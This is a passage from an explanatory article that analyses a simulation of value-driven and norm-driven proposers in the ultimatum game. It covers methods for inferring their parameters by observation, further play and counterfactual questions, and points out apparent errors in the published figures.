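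Repeated play is a harder test for the value-driven player, which can't change and so can't reproduce the slow rise in human demands. For rounds 2 to 10, Mercuur and colleagues started the learning models from people's actual first-round behaviour. The norm-driven proposers closely reproduced the rise, but acceptance by norm-driven responders immediately dropped to about half. Each responder had taken the first demand it saw as its limit, and about half of the next demands were higher. The money-maximiser missed the human averages for both demands and acceptance, although some of its small rises and falls resembled people's.

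A mixed population with about ten norm followers out of 32 matched human behaviour best, with most of its averages inside the human intervals, but it did not reproduce the rise in acceptance after the fifth round. Values kept the simulated players near human behaviour, while norms moved them away from it in the practice rounds and towards it in repeated play. The claim that values are the static part of behaviour and norms the changing part is based on these results.

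The best mixture also depended on the role. Simulated proposers behaved most like people when nearly all agents followed norms, while simulated responders did so when most agents followed values. Mercuur and colleagues warn against concluding that people propose by norms and respond by values, because demands and acceptance rates influence each other. Having many norm followers may lower the acceptance rate just because they demand more.

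Mercuur released the code the same year in the Computational Model Library, as *Agents with Values and Norms in the Ultimatum Game* (2019). In the model's description, the researchers suggest that a theory of when people use norms instead of values could better explain how much they accept. In the 2020 simulation, every player instead uses both at once.

### The value demand

The value demand is what the proposer would ask for if it followed only its values. It depends on the importance difference *di*, which is how much more the proposer cares about wealth than about fairness. Wealth has importance 1 + 0.5*di* and fairness 1 − 0.5*di*, so the two always add up to 2. Schwartz found that people who value wealth tend to value fairness less, and the model makes this tendency a perfect trade-off. It therefore can't represent someone who cares a great deal about both, or little about either.

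A demand *d* from a pie *P* satisfies the two values to the following degrees:

s_w = *d*/*P* for wealth, and

s_f = 1 − |0.5*P* − *d*| / (0.5*P*) for fairness.

If the pie is 1,000, a demand of 600 satisfies wealth to degree 0.6 and fairness to degree 0.8. An even split satisfies fairness completely. The proposer then chooses the demand with the highest utility:

u(*d*) = −(1 + 0.5*di*) / (s_w + 0.5) − (1 − 0.5*di*) / (s_f + 0.5).

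Each term is a penalty for falling short of a value. The penalty shrinks as the value is better satisfied, but by less and less, which makes compromises attractive. Mercuur and colleagues also tried multiplying each value's importance by how well it is satisfied and summing the products. With that rule, a proposer would demand exactly half until *di* passed two thirds, and everything after that.

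A proposer with *di* = 0 cares equally about wealth and fairness. Its utility is −1.667 if it demands 500, −1.665 if it demands 525, and −1.678 if it demands 600. The best of these demands is 525, slightly above half. At an even split, fairness is fully satisfied but wealth is only half satisfied, so a little more wealth is worth a small loss of fairness.

For demands of at least half the pie, setting the slope of the utility to zero gives the best demand directly:

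*d*/*P* = (5 − k) / (4 + 2k), where k = √(2(1 − 0.5*di*) / (1 + 0.5*di*)).

With a pie of 1,000, this formula and its limits give the following value demands.

| Importance difference (*di*) | Value demand |
|---|---|
| −0.12 or less | 500 |
| 0 | 525 |
| 0.5 | 631 |
| 1 | 743 |
| 1.5 | 881 |
| 1.79 or more | 1,000 |

The value demand never falls below 500, because raising a demand below half makes the split both more profitable for the proposer and more equal. A proposer with *di* = −0.2 and one with *di* = −2 therefore have the same value demand and behave identically in every round. An observer can learn that both care enough about fairness to want an even split, but not how much more each would sacrifice for it in another situation.

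Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues print the utility formula without the "1 −" in the fairness term, in both the preprint and the published version. Taken literally, it rewards the proposer for moving away from an even split, and every proposer with *di* between −2 and 2 would demand the whole pie. The 2019 paper includes the "1 −", and the simulation almost certainly did too, because the 2020 paper gives 1.79 as the highest *di* that affects the demand, which is exactly where the demand under the correct formula reaches 1,000.

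The lower end of that range seems to contain a smaller error. The paper gives it as −0.15, but the value demand already reaches 500 at −0.12. According to the paper, the estimating program tries 19,392 combinations of *di* and the weight on values, in steps of 0.01. There are 101 possible weights from 0 to 1, which leaves 192 values of *di*, exactly as many as there are from −0.12 to 1.79.

### The norm demand

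The norm demand is what the proposer would ask for if it followed only the norm. Players never change roles, so a proposer never sees what other proposers do. It has to work out what people expect from the replies it receives. The model treats a refusal as a sign that the demand was higher than responders expect, and an acceptance as a sign that it was no higher than they expect. The norm demand lies halfway between the two most telling replies:

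norm demand = (lowest rejected demand + highest accepted demand) / 2.

If responders have accepted 550 and 600 and rejected 700 and 800, the norm demand is 650.

This formula needs at least one reply of each kind. In 2019, a norm-driven player that lacked one of them chose at random. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues added a rule for each of the three missing cases:

- Before any replies, the proposer draws its norm demand from a normal distribution with mean 561.8 and standard deviation 128.9, which matches people's first-round demands. It doesn't remember this number afterwards.
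- If it has seen only rejections, it takes the midpoint between its lowest rejected demand and half the pie.
- If it has seen only acceptances, it takes the midpoint between its highest accepted demand and the whole pie.

Once the proposer has seen both an acceptance and a rejection, the norm demand changes only when a reply sets a new highest accepted demand or a new lowest rejected one. In the example above, an acceptance at 590 or a rejection at 750 would change nothing, but an acceptance at 640 would raise the norm demand to 670. The proposer also never discards old replies, so one unusually strict responder can keep the norm demand low for the rest of the game. A real person judging what is normal would probably notice that nine out of ten people accept 600 and give less weight to the one who didn't.

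### Combining the two demands

The proposer's actual demand is a weighted average:

demand = *vw* × value demand + (1 − *vw*) × norm demand.

The value-norm weight *vw* ranges from 0, where a proposer ignores its own values, to 1, where it ignores the norm. Both *vw* and *di* stay the same throughout the game, so after the first round only the replies can change what a proposer demands.

Suppose a proposer has *di* = 0.5, which gives a value demand of 631, and weighs values and the norm equally. In the first round it draws a norm demand of 573, so it asks for 602. If the responder accepts, the norm demand becomes (602 + 1,000) / 2 = 801, and the proposer asks for 716 in the second round. If the responder refuses 602 instead, the norm demand becomes (602 + 500) / 2 = 551, and the proposer asks for 591. If the responder accepts 602 and then refuses 716, the norm demand becomes (602 + 716) /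 2 = 659, and the proposer next asks for 645.

The simulated proposer chooses its value demand as if responders were certain to accept, and it treats a refusal only as evidence about the norm. So these adjustments don't come from fear of refusal, although they look as if they do. The proposer also makes no mistakes, apart from rounding to whole numbers. The design therefore rules out fear of refusal and mistakes, two of the usual explanations of an even split.

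Responders use a similar formula to calculate a threshold, and refuse any demand above it. The value part of the threshold comes from the same utility formula, and the norm part is the average of the demands the responder has seen. For example, a responder with *di* = 0 has a value threshold of 525. If it has seen demands that average 575 and gives equal weight to values and the norm, it accepts demands up to 550.

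The averaging rule agrees with one of Cooper and Dutcher's findings about people, that a responder is less likely to accept a given offer if the previous offer was larger. In the simulation, a generous offer is a low demand, so it lowers the responder's average and makes the responder stricter in the next round. But Cooper and Dutcher conclude that reciprocity explains their data best, meaning that people return kind or unkind treatment. The simulated responders do not reciprocate and only update their estimate of what is normal.

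### Fitting the simulation to people

Each simulated player receives its own *di* and *vw* from two normal distributions. To choose the means and standard deviations, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ran the game with many settings, using up to 30 random starting points for each, and kept the setting whose results were closest to the human data in rounds 1 and 10. The following table compares those results with the human data.

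| | People, round 1 | Simulation, round 1 | People, round 10 | Simulation, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average demand | 561.8 | 557.9 | 584.2 | 646.8 |
| Standard deviation of demands | 128.9 | 91.1 | 98.7 | 90.9 |
| Acceptance rate | 80.6% | 87.6% | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| Standard deviation of acceptance | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation of value demands | 128.9 (assumed) | 109.2 | 122.5 (assumed) | 109.2 |

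Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the simulated distribution "fairly close" to the human one, with a normalised error of 11.0. That description fits the average demand in round 1, but a close match is easier there because the simulated proposers draw their first norm demand from the human distribution. Two of the five measures add little evidence. The spread of human value demands is an assumption, since nobody observed those demands, and the researchers included it to make sure that the simulated players differ in their values. The spread of human acceptance follows from the acceptance rate, because each reply is either yes or no.

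The fit in round 10 is poor. People raised their average demand by 22 between the two rounds, but the simulated proposers raised theirs by 89. People's demands also became more similar over time, while the simulated demands stayed as varied as before.

The rule for proposers that have seen only acceptances may cause much of the excess. A proposer that wants an even split, weighs values and the norm equally, and starts with the average norm first demands 531. If it never meets a refusal, its demands rise to 633, 658 and 665, and gradually approach 667. Simulated responders accept about nine in ten demands, so many proposers will go several rounds without a refusal. A person who has just had a demand for 531 accepted doesn't usually conclude that people expect her to keep over 750. The simulation therefore exaggerates how far the norm moves, which probably makes the norm's influence easier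 to detect than it would be in people.

### Two pairs of numbers in the wrong places

The 2020 paper reports a best fit with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 for *di*, and a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.14 for *vw*. These two pairs appear to be swapped, because several other numbers in the two studies make sense only if each pair belongs to the other parameter. Neither version of the paper corrects them.

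The weight *vw* has to lie between 0 and 1. With the printed mean and standard deviation, only about 22% of the players would have a weight in that range, compared with about 95% after the swap. The researchers also say they tried means between 0 and 1 for *vw*, which rules out −0.6, and between −1 and 1 for *di*, which allows it. Mercuur and colleagues' best fit for *di* in 2019 had a mean of −0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.14, almost the same as the pair the later paper prints for *vw*.

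The value demands are a more direct check because they depend only on *di*. Their standard deviation would be about 54 with the printed distribution for *di*, but it is about 111 with the swapped one, close to the reported 109.2. The swapped parameters also give an average first-round demand of about 559 with a standard deviation of 95, close to the reported 557.9 and 91.1. The error therefore seems to be in the text, not the simulation.

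The acceptance rates also raise doubt about which rule the simulated responders followed. If responders calculate thresholds much as proposers calculate demands, the two should cover a similar range in the first round, and a responder with a random partner should accept roughly half of the demands. The paper reports 88%. The simulation may have kept the more lenient rule from 2019, which produced an acceptance rate of 82% that year. Under that rule, value-driven responders compared the utility of accepting with the utility of refusing, and treated a refusal as perfectly fair but worth no money. With the constants in the 2020 formula, a responder with *di* = 0 would then accept demands of up to about 825, compared with a value threshold of 525 under the 2020 rule. For an observer who can see every reply, the choice of rule doesn't change how a proposer's demands follow from its values and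 norm, but it does affect how many refusals there are to learn from.

If the swap is right, about two thirds of the simulated proposers have a *di* below −0.12, so they all have a value demand of 500. This is strange, because Mercuur and colleagues chose the formula expecting it to produce a bell curve of demands. Proposers in this group can still give the norm different weights, but this affects their demands only when the norm demand is not 500.

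## Two ways to reduce the ambiguity: further play and counterfactual questions

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use a second program, called the profiling agent, to work out a simulated proposer's *di* and *vw*. It has access to the proposer's formula and to every demand and reply.

### Trying every combination

The profiling agent finds the numbers by brute force. It takes a candidate pair, such as *di* = 0.5 and *vw* = 0.3, and calculates what a proposer with these numbers would have demanded in each round, given the replies it had received by then. If it has observed *m* rounds, the candidate's error is the average gap between predicted and actual demands:

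error = (|predicted₁ − actual₁| + … + |predicted_m − actual_m|) / *m*.

The program repeats this for all 19,392 pairs on its grid of 192 values of *di* and 101 values of *vw*. It then keeps every pair with the smallest error. If several pairs tie, the observations are ambiguous. A faster search that stopped at the first good fit would miss these ties.

The search always finds a pair with the smallest error, even for a proposer that doesn't follow the formula at all, so a unique estimate can still be wrong. Counting exact ties makes sense only for a perfectly consistent proposer. A person might demand 640 in one round and 655 in the next for no particular reason. No pair would then fit her demands perfectly, and one would nearly always fit slightly better than the rest by chance. An observer of real people would therefore have to keep all the pairs that fit almost as well as the best one.

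Estimates at the ends of the grid can also be misleading. Proposers with a *di* of −0.12 or less all behave alike, but the grid contains only one such value, so the program can count −0.12 as a unique solution when the true value is −2.

The proposer draws its first norm demand at random, so no observer could work it out from the replies. The paper doesn't explain what the profiling agent uses instead in the first round. From the second round on, the agent can calculate the norm demand exactly.

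### One demand with many explanations

Suppose a simulated proposer starts with three practice rounds in which an experimenter sets its demands. The pie is 1,000. Responders accept a demand for 480 and reject demands for 720 and 800, so the norm demand is halfway between 480 and 720, at 600. The proposer then chooses a demand for the first time and asks for 650. Before any responder answers, the observer pauses the game. (In the actual simulation, proposers choose all of their demands. The practice rounds keep the example simple, because demands set by an experimenter reveal nothing about the proposer.)

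The proposer asked for 50 more than the norm, so its values must favour a demand above the norm. But it may be giving full weight to values that favour a moderate demand, or a small weight to values that favour a high one. The following three candidates all fit.

| Value demand | Approximate *di* | *vw* | Demand if the norm demand is 600 | Demand if the norm demand is 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 0.59 | 1 | 650 | 650 |
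| 700 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 650 | 700 |
| 800 | 1.23 | 0.25 | 650 | 725 |

Any other pair fits equally well if *vw* × (value demand − 600) = 50. The simulation rounds demands to whole numbers, so pairs that nearly satisfy this equation can also fit, and about 80 of the 19,392 pairs on the grid predict a demand of exactly 650.

These candidates are quite different proposers. The first ignores the norm and cares somewhat more about wealth than about fairness. The third cares far more about wealth but mostly does what is normal. If the observer picks the wrong one, his predictions will still be perfect as long as the norm demand stays at 600. When it moves to 700, the three candidates ask for 650, 700 and 725, so one new demand is enough to tell them apart.

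### Why two different norms are enough

The example follows a general rule. Let V be the value demand, and suppose the observer sees demands d₁ and d₂ when the norm demands are N₁ and N₂. According to the formula,

d₁ = *vw* × V + (1 − *vw*) × N₁, and

d₂ = *vw* × V + (1 − *vw*) × N₂.

Subtracting the first line from the second removes V, which is the same in both rounds, and leaves d₂ − d₁ = (1 − *vw*)(N₂ − N₁). Therefore

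*vw* = 1 − (d₂ − d₁) / (N₂ − N₁).

If the norm demand rises by 100 and the proposer's demand rises by 50, half of the change has passed through, so *vw* is 0.5. The first line then gives the value demand:

V = (d₁ − (1 − *vw*) × N₁) / *vw* = (650 − 300) / 0.5 = 700.

The observer can read off *di* from V, because each value demand between 500 and 1,000 belongs to one *di*, up to rounding.

On a graph of demands against norm demands, all of a proposer's choices lie on a straight line with a slope of 1 − *vw*. It takes two points to determine this line. A third point at another norm demand would test the formula itself. If the three points were far from any straight line, the proposer would not be combining values and norms in this way.

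More rounds at the same norm demand only repeat the same point, so an observer could watch ten rounds and learn no more than from one. This happens often in ordinary play, because many replies leave the norm demand unchanged.

Very small changes are also of little use. If the norm demand rises from 600 to 601, the second and third candidates predict 650.5 and 650.75, which both round to 651. If the norm demand rises by 10 and the resulting demand by 5, the rule again gives a *vw* of 0.5, but because of rounding, the true weight could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.6 and the value demand anywhere from about 684 to 724. When the norm demand rises by 100, rounding can shift the estimated weight by only about 0.01.

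The rule fails completely for a proposer whose *vw* is 0. Such a proposer always demands what is normal, so all 192 values of *di* fit it equally well, whatever the norm, and the formula for V would require dividing by zero. Small weights cause a milder version of this problem. With a *vw* of 0.1, a difference of 10 between two value demands changes the actual demand by only 1, so several neighbouring values of *di* usually predict the same whole number. Varying the norm reveals how much weight a proposer gives to its values, but it reveals the values themselves only if that weight is large enough to affect the proposer's actions.

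Varied conditions also helped the observer in Amin and Singh's mazes. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) uses a different rule to choose the mazes. In its illustration, an expert walks to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. Three mazes, chosen one after another, were enough to locate all three goals and most of the lava.

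To choose each new maze, their program works out the best plan it could make for every available maze with its current beliefs, and estimates how much less reward that plan would earn than one based on the expert's true goals. It then asks the expert to walk through the maze with the largest expected loss. Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer this to reducing uncertainty in general, because some uncertainty never affects a decision, such as whether there is a reward on a square that no sensible route would cross. By this standard, an observer who only wants to play the ultimatum game for a proposer with a *vw* of 0 doesn't need to know its *di*, but he would if he also had to make decisions for the proposer where no norm applied.

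### Further play

In ordinary play, the observer has to wait for responders to change the norm demand. In both of the methods that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose, the profiling agent changes it instead. They call the first search-space exploration. The profiling agent takes over as responder and repeats the following steps:

1. It asks the proposer, "What would your next demand be?"
2. It adds the answer to its data, together with the norm demand at that moment, and searches the grid again.
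3. It stops if only one pair is left or if it has reached a fixed limit on the number of questions.
4. Otherwise it replies to the demand. It rejects demands lower than any rejected before and accepts demands higher than any accepted before.
5. It calculates the new norm demand and returns to the first step.

The first question may yield no new information. The program asks it before giving any reply of its own, so if the last reply in the real game left the norm demand unchanged, the answer only repeats a demand the program has already observed.

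In the example, the demand for 650 can serve as the first answer. It lies between the highest accepted demand (480) and the lowest rejected one (720), so the description in the fourth step is consistent with either reply. If the program accepts, the norm demand becomes (720 + 650) / 2 = 685, and the three candidates predict next demands of 650, 692.5 and 713.75. If it rejects, the norm demand becomes (650 + 480) / 2 = 565, and the predictions are 650, 632.5 and 623.75.

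Accepting is the better choice here because it moves the predictions further apart. An acceptance moves the norm demand by half the distance between the new demand and the old highest accepted one, which is 85. A rejection moves it by half the distance to the old lowest rejected demand, which is 35. A program could compare the two distances and choose the more informative reply, but the published algorithm doesn't. It first checks whether it can reject a demand and considers accepting only if it can't, so it would reject 650.

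Later questions tend to add less, whichever reply the program gives. Suppose the second candidate is the true one, with a value demand of 700 and a *vw* of 0.5. If the program keeps accepting, the norm demand rises from 600 to 685, then to about 706 and 711, and never gets much past 713. If the program follows the printed order instead, the norm demand falls to 565, then to about 557, and settles near 554. The proposer then repeats a demand that the program has already rejected. The program accepts it this time because it is no longer lower than the lowest rejected demand, and the norm demand jumps to about 627. By then, several questions may have produced only very small changes.

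### Counterfactual questions

In the second method, the profiling agent asks what the proposer would demand next if the responder in a past round had given the opposite reply.

To choose the round, the program calculates, for each past reply, the norm demand that would result if that reply were reversed, and measures how far this is from the nearest norm demand already observed. It asks about the round with the largest distance, adds the answer to its data and searches the grid again. It repeats this until one pair is left or it has asked as many questions as there were original rounds.

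In the example, the program has seen a norm demand of 600 and can reverse the reply in any of the three practice rounds.

| Reversed reply | New norm demand | Distance from 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 480 rejected instead of accepted | (480 + 500) / 2 = 490 | 110 |
| 720 accepted instead of rejected | (720 + 800) / 2 = 760 | 160 |
| 800 accepted instead of rejected | (800 + 720) / 2 = 760 | 160 |

The first reversal would leave the proposer with only rejections, so the new norm demand would be halfway between 480 and half the pie. The other two reversals tie, but asking about 720 is more natural because the alternative requires imagining that responders refused 720 but accepted 800. At a norm demand of 760, the three candidates predict 650, 730 and 770.

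This calculation assumes that 720 moves from the rejected demands to the accepted ones. The printed algorithm adds it to the accepted demands but never removes it from the rejected ones. If 720 stayed in both lists, the norm demand would be 720 and the predictions would be 650, 710 and 740. The researchers probably meant to remove it, since the proposer has to imagine an acceptance instead of a rejection.

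The rule for choosing a round works well for the first question but can choose poorly later. Suppose the program already has data for norm demands of 500 and 800, and the next round can produce either 650 or 900. The rule chooses 650, because it is 150 away from the nearest earlier norm demand, while 900 is only 100 away. But two straight lines that almost agree at 500 and 800 must also almost agree at 650, so the answer will add very little. 900 would be the better choice because the lines can differ more there.

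### Why a wider spread saves questions

If two candidates predict the same demand at one norm, their predictions at another norm differ by the change in the norm demand multiplied by the difference between their weights. The first and third candidates have weights of 1 and 0.25, so their predictions differ by 0.75 times the change.

| What the observer does | Norm demand | Predictions of the three candidates | Gap between highest and lowest |
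|---|---|---|---|
| Watches another round at the same norm | 600 | 650, 650, 650 | 0 |
| Rejects 650 | 565 | 650, 632.5, 623.75 | 26.25 |
| Accepts 650 | 685 | 650, 692.5, 713.75 | 63.75 |
| Asks what would follow if 720 had been accepted | 760 | 650, 730, 770 | 120 |

Any one of the last three rows separates these candidates, but the grid also contains neighbouring weights such as 0.50 and 0.51. The observer has to change the norm demand by 100 to move their predictions a full unit apart. Accepting 650 changes it by 85, so some neighbours may still round to the same demand and the program may have to ask again. The counterfactual question changes it by 160, which will usually leave far fewer pairs after one answer.

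Counterfactual questions can do this because they can reverse the most extreme replies in the proposer's history. In further play, the program can only reply to the proposer's current demand, which is often close to the middle of the range. The advantage is smaller if the history contains no extreme replies, and it disappears if no possible reversal would move the norm demand far.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also tried letting the profiling agent set the norm demand directly. At a norm demand of 0, the three candidates would ask for 650, 350 and 200, a gap of 450 between the highest and lowest. Since hardly any group expects proposers to ask for nothing, they also tried a more realistic range of 500 to 1,000. At 1,000, the candidates would ask for 650, 850 and 950.

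All these methods use the norm demand as a stand-in for what the observer really wants, a question to which the remaining explanations predict different answers. *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types* (2018) proposes searching for such questions directly. The experimenter writes down each competing explanation as a model that gives the probability of every possible result. A computer then searches for the version of the experiment in which these probabilities differ most between the models. With the simulated proposer's formula, moving the norm demand as far as possible usually leads to the same choice, because the models' predictions grow steadily further apart as the norm moves away from what the observer has already seen. But if people followed a norm only when it seemed reasonable, two different people might both ignore a norm demand of 1,000, and a question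 with a more moderate demand would reveal more.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to teach robots what people want. The program starts with many guesses about how much a person cares about different features of a task, such as taking a short route or keeping coffee away from electronics. It takes several very different guesses and works out what the robot should do if each were true. It then shows the person the two resulting routes that would reveal most about her preferences and asks which she prefers. It also generates new settings, for example by moving the objects on a table, to find one in which the routes differ more clearly. Tung and colleagues call this counterfactual reasoning, but their program varies the person's assumed preferences, while Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues ask the proposer to imagine a different past.

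Tung and colleagues tested the program with 25 people, who answered six questions per task with each of three methods. In the table task, the median correlation between the inferred and intended rewards was 0.97 for the program, 0.75 for random routes in random settings, and 0.51 for a method that tried variations on its current best guess. In a delivery task, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. The program's advantage was statistically significant in every comparison except 0.97 against 0.75. The participants had been told what to prefer, so that the inferred rewards could be checked against a known answer. The study therefore shows that well-chosen questions can recover preferences people are trying to express, but it doesn't test whether the questions would uncover what people want for themselves.

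Questions need to be clear as well as varied, because even one that separates the explanations perfectly in theory is of little use if the person can't understand it. In simulated deliveries, random routes in random settings did about as well as Tung and colleagues' own method or better, but human participants found comparisons between such routes harder to make.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, address this by having a robot tell people what to pay attention to. The robot first learns from demonstrations and identifies which features the person taught badly. It discards its beliefs about those features, keeps its beliefs about the others, and chooses questions about the badly taught ones. In simulations, starting from these revised beliefs improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The robot also explains what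 it is unsure about and asks the person to concentrate on that. In a study with human users, the revised beliefs and the explanations each improved the robot's estimates, and using both improved them more. Similarly, the profiling agent could tell the proposer that it wants to know how much other people's replies matter to her.

### The side-game assumption

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat the extra rounds in both methods as a "side-game". The proposer answers as if the new or reversed replies were real, but they don't affect what it does afterwards. This is easy with a simulated proposer, because the program can calculate its answers from a copy of its history and then delete the copy.

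Without this assumption, the observer's questions would change the proposer's later behaviour. Suppose again that the true proposer has a value demand of 700 and a *vw* of 0.5. If it remembered that the profiling agent had accepted 650, its norm demand in the real game would be 685. It would then demand about 692 instead of 650 from the next responder, and a responder who accepted would receive about 42 less because of the observer's experiment. The estimate would be no worse, since *di* and *vw* stay the same and the observer could treat the extra rounds as ordinary ones.

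A human proposer might not satisfy the assumption. She has to treat the program's replies as evidence of what people expect while she answers, because otherwise her idea of the norm won't change, and then disregard them afterwards. If she knows that the program chose its replies to study her, she has a good reason to disregard them from the start. She would then keep asking for 650, and the profiling agent would conclude that she ignores norms and that 650 is exactly what she would ask for based on her values alone. In fact, she may care a great deal about what other people expect but not count a program as one of them.

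## What the simulation found and how far it can be trusted

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested the profiling agent on simulated proposers from 100 runs of the ultimatum game, each lasting 20 rounds. They varied how many rounds the agent could observe and measured its precision and confidence. To measure precision, they squared the gaps between a proposer's actual demands and those predicted from the estimated *di* and *vw*, averaged them and took the square root, so large errors count for more. Confidence depends on how many pairs of *di* and *vw* fit equally well, and is greatest when only one pair is left.

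### Watching alone

The predicted demands were very accurate. After ten observed rounds, the error was 0.082 on a pie of 1,000, which the researchers attribute to rounding. Predictions from fewer than four rounds were also very close to the actual demands, but the researchers note that most of these estimates would fail at other norm demands. After one to four rounds, an average of 69.2 pairs fitted equally well, less than 0.4% of the 19,392 pairs on the grid. A few rounds therefore rule out nearly all pairs, but those that remain can describe very different proposers, like the three candidates who all asked for 650.

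Confidence rose steeply up to the fourth round and then levelled off. Even with many more rounds, the program found a unique pair for only about 60% of proposers. The way proposers learn the norm probably explains much of this limit, because fewer replies change the norm demand as the game goes on.

Counting unique solutions can also exaggerate the ambiguity, because a tie between weights of 0.50 and 0.51 counts the same as a tie between two opposite characters. After ten rounds, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.021 for *di* and 0.008 for *vw*. These figures are too small to be the spread across proposers, so they are presumably the spread among the pairs that fit the same proposer, averaged over all proposers. Since one step on the grid is 0.01, many of the tied pairs may be close together and lead to nearly the same decisions.

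But this average could include a few extreme cases. A proposer that gives its values no weight is consistent with all 192 values of *di*, which have a standard deviation of 0.55. Four such proposers in a hundred would produce the average spread of 0.021, even if the estimates for everyone else had no spread.

### What the questions added

Both ways of questioning the proposer made unique estimates much more common. The table below shows the results when the program had first watched ten rounds.

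| Method | Unique estimates | Average number of questions | Error in demands | Standard deviation of *di* estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 57.4% | none | 0.082 | 0.021 |
| Further play | 86.7% | 8.2 | 0.095 | 0.011 |
| Counterfactual questions | 83.5% | 1.8 | 0.098 | 0.013 |

Further play raised the share of unique estimates by 29.3 percentage points, or 3.6 points per question. Counterfactual questions raised it by 26.1 points, or 14.5 per question. Across the whole study, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report average gains per question of 4.1% from further play and 16.5% from counterfactual questions. On either set of figures, the gain per question was about four times as large with counterfactual questions. Counterfactual questions also changed the norm more. The standard deviation of the norms the program had observed started at 36.1 and rose to 42.6 with further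 play and to 45.5 with counterfactual questions, which were far fewer.

The average of 1.8 questions probably combines two groups that were asked very different numbers of questions. With ten observed rounds, the program can ask up to ten counterfactual questions, so the 16.5% of proposers who remained ambiguous should have received all ten. They alone would account for 1.65 of the 1.8. That leaves 0.15 for the 26.1% whose ambiguity the program resolved, which is less than one question each, so the program must sometimes have stopped slightly earlier than the algorithm implies. Still, the figures suggest that one question was usually enough when the method worked, and that further questions rarely helped when the first one failed.

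### Two figures that don't match

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also write that further play produced a unique solution in 33.2% of the ambiguous cases, and counterfactual questions in 27.2%. Their results for ten rounds imply much higher rates. Watching left 42.6% of proposers ambiguous. Further play resolved 29.3 percentage points, or 69% of the ambiguous cases, and counterfactual questions resolved 26.1 points, or 61%.

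The lower figures could be averages over different numbers of observed rounds. If so, the methods must have worked much less well when they started from other numbers of rounds than ten. This is plausible for counterfactual questions after only one or two rounds, when the program has few replies to reverse. It is harder to see why further play would do so badly.

Alternatively, 33.2% and 27.2% could be shares of all proposers, not just the ambiguous ones. They would then be close to the gains of 29.3 and 26.1 points after ten rounds. Dividing them by the reported gains per question also gives 8.1 and 1.6 questions, close to the 8.2 and 1.8 in the table. But this reading contradicts the researchers' wording, and it implies that further play took about 6.5 more questions on average, not the 4.9 they report.

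One of the numbers may also be wrong. The preprint and the published version contain the same figures, so comparing them doesn't show whether there is an error. On the literal reading, about two thirds of ambiguous proposers stay ambiguous after further play. If the ten-round results are typical, only about a third do.

### Setting the norm directly

In the third variant, the program sets the norm demand itself. When it could choose any norm demand from 0 to 1,000 and ask up to 20 questions, it found a unique pair for 97% of proposers on average. Some of the remaining 3% may give their values no weight.

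With the more realistic range of 500 to 1,000, the method did slightly better than further play if the program had already watched at least six rounds. After ten rounds, this means slightly more than 86.7% of estimates were unique, so most of the advantage over further play came from norms that hardly any real group would have. With fewer than six rounds, the method's results fell between those of the other two methods.

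### Is a unique estimate correct?

Neither precision nor confidence measures how close the estimated *di* and *vw* were to the true ones. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues created the proposers and knew their true numbers, so they could have measured this directly, but they don't report doing so.

Researchers who fit models to behaviour call this test parameter recovery. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a methods guide, describes it as a crucial part of any model-based analysis. The researcher simulates behaviour with known parameters, estimates the parameters from that behaviour, and compares the estimates with the known values. The estimates should correlate closely with those values and should not be systematically too high or too low.

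In the guide's example, a simulated gambler chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines. The two parameters are how quickly the gambler learns from wins and losses and how consistently it picks the machine that seems better. Across 1,000 such simulations, the estimates of consistency were good when it was between 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimates of both parameters were worse. The ultimatum game simulation has a similar weakness, because a low *vw* makes *di* hard to estimate.

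This test is feasible in research on the ultimatum game. In *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis*, Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2024) studied 186 twins who each responded to 48 offers in a brain scanner. Their model estimated what a person first considered a fair offer, how sensitive they were to unfairness, and how quickly they adjusted their idea of fairness. They ran a parameter recovery test and checked whether their method could identify which of several models had produced simulated choices.

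### One grid point for many different proposers

The simulation would probably fail a recovery test of *di* for most proposers, because the program cannot give an estimate below −0.12, even when the true value is lower.

If the published means and standard deviations of *di* and *vw* are swapped, as seems likely, *di* has a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.14. The limit of −0.12 is then (−0.12 + 0.6) / 1.14 = 0.42 standard deviations above the mean, and 66% of a normal distribution lies below that point. Another 2% of proposers have a *di* above 1.79, where the value demand is always 1,000. The grid can therefore represent *di* for only the remaining 32%.

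After further play, 86.7% of proposers had a unique estimate. Even if these included all of the 32% whose true *di* is on the grid, the other 55 percentage points would be proposers whose true *di* is off it. At least 63% of the unique estimates would therefore be a limit of the grid instead of the proposer's actual *di*. The researchers don't make this calculation, and it depends on the swap being right.

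The errors would also be large. Proposers below the limit would have an average *di* of about −1.2. At that value, fairness has an importance of 1.6 and wealth 0.4, so the proposer cares four times as much about fairness as about wealth. At the estimated −0.12, fairness and wealth are almost equally important, at 1.06 and 0.94.

This makes no difference to the proposer's demands in the ultimatum game, where both numbers lead to a value demand of 500. But it could matter if a program used the estimate to choose between two outcomes on the proposer's behalf. In the first, both people receive 300 euros. In the second, the proposer receives 700 and the other person 300. If we apply the simulation's utility formula and count the equal outcome as completely fair, a proposer with a *di* of −1.2 prefers the first (−1.57 against −1.79), while one with a *di* of −0.12 prefers the second (−1.75 against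 −1.88). The program would choose the second outcome, although the proposer would prefer the equal one even with 400 euros less.

The share of unique estimates also depends on where the grid begins. If the program had searched from −0.15, the lower limit the paper gives, the grid would have had three more values, and four values of *di* would have produced a value demand of 500. No proposer in this group could then have had a unique estimate. Most of the unique estimates would have become ambiguous, and the overall share could not have been much more than a third, even with the same proposers and evidence. The guide to computational modelling warns that an estimate at the limit of the permitted range is often a sign of trouble.

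### The same formula on both sides

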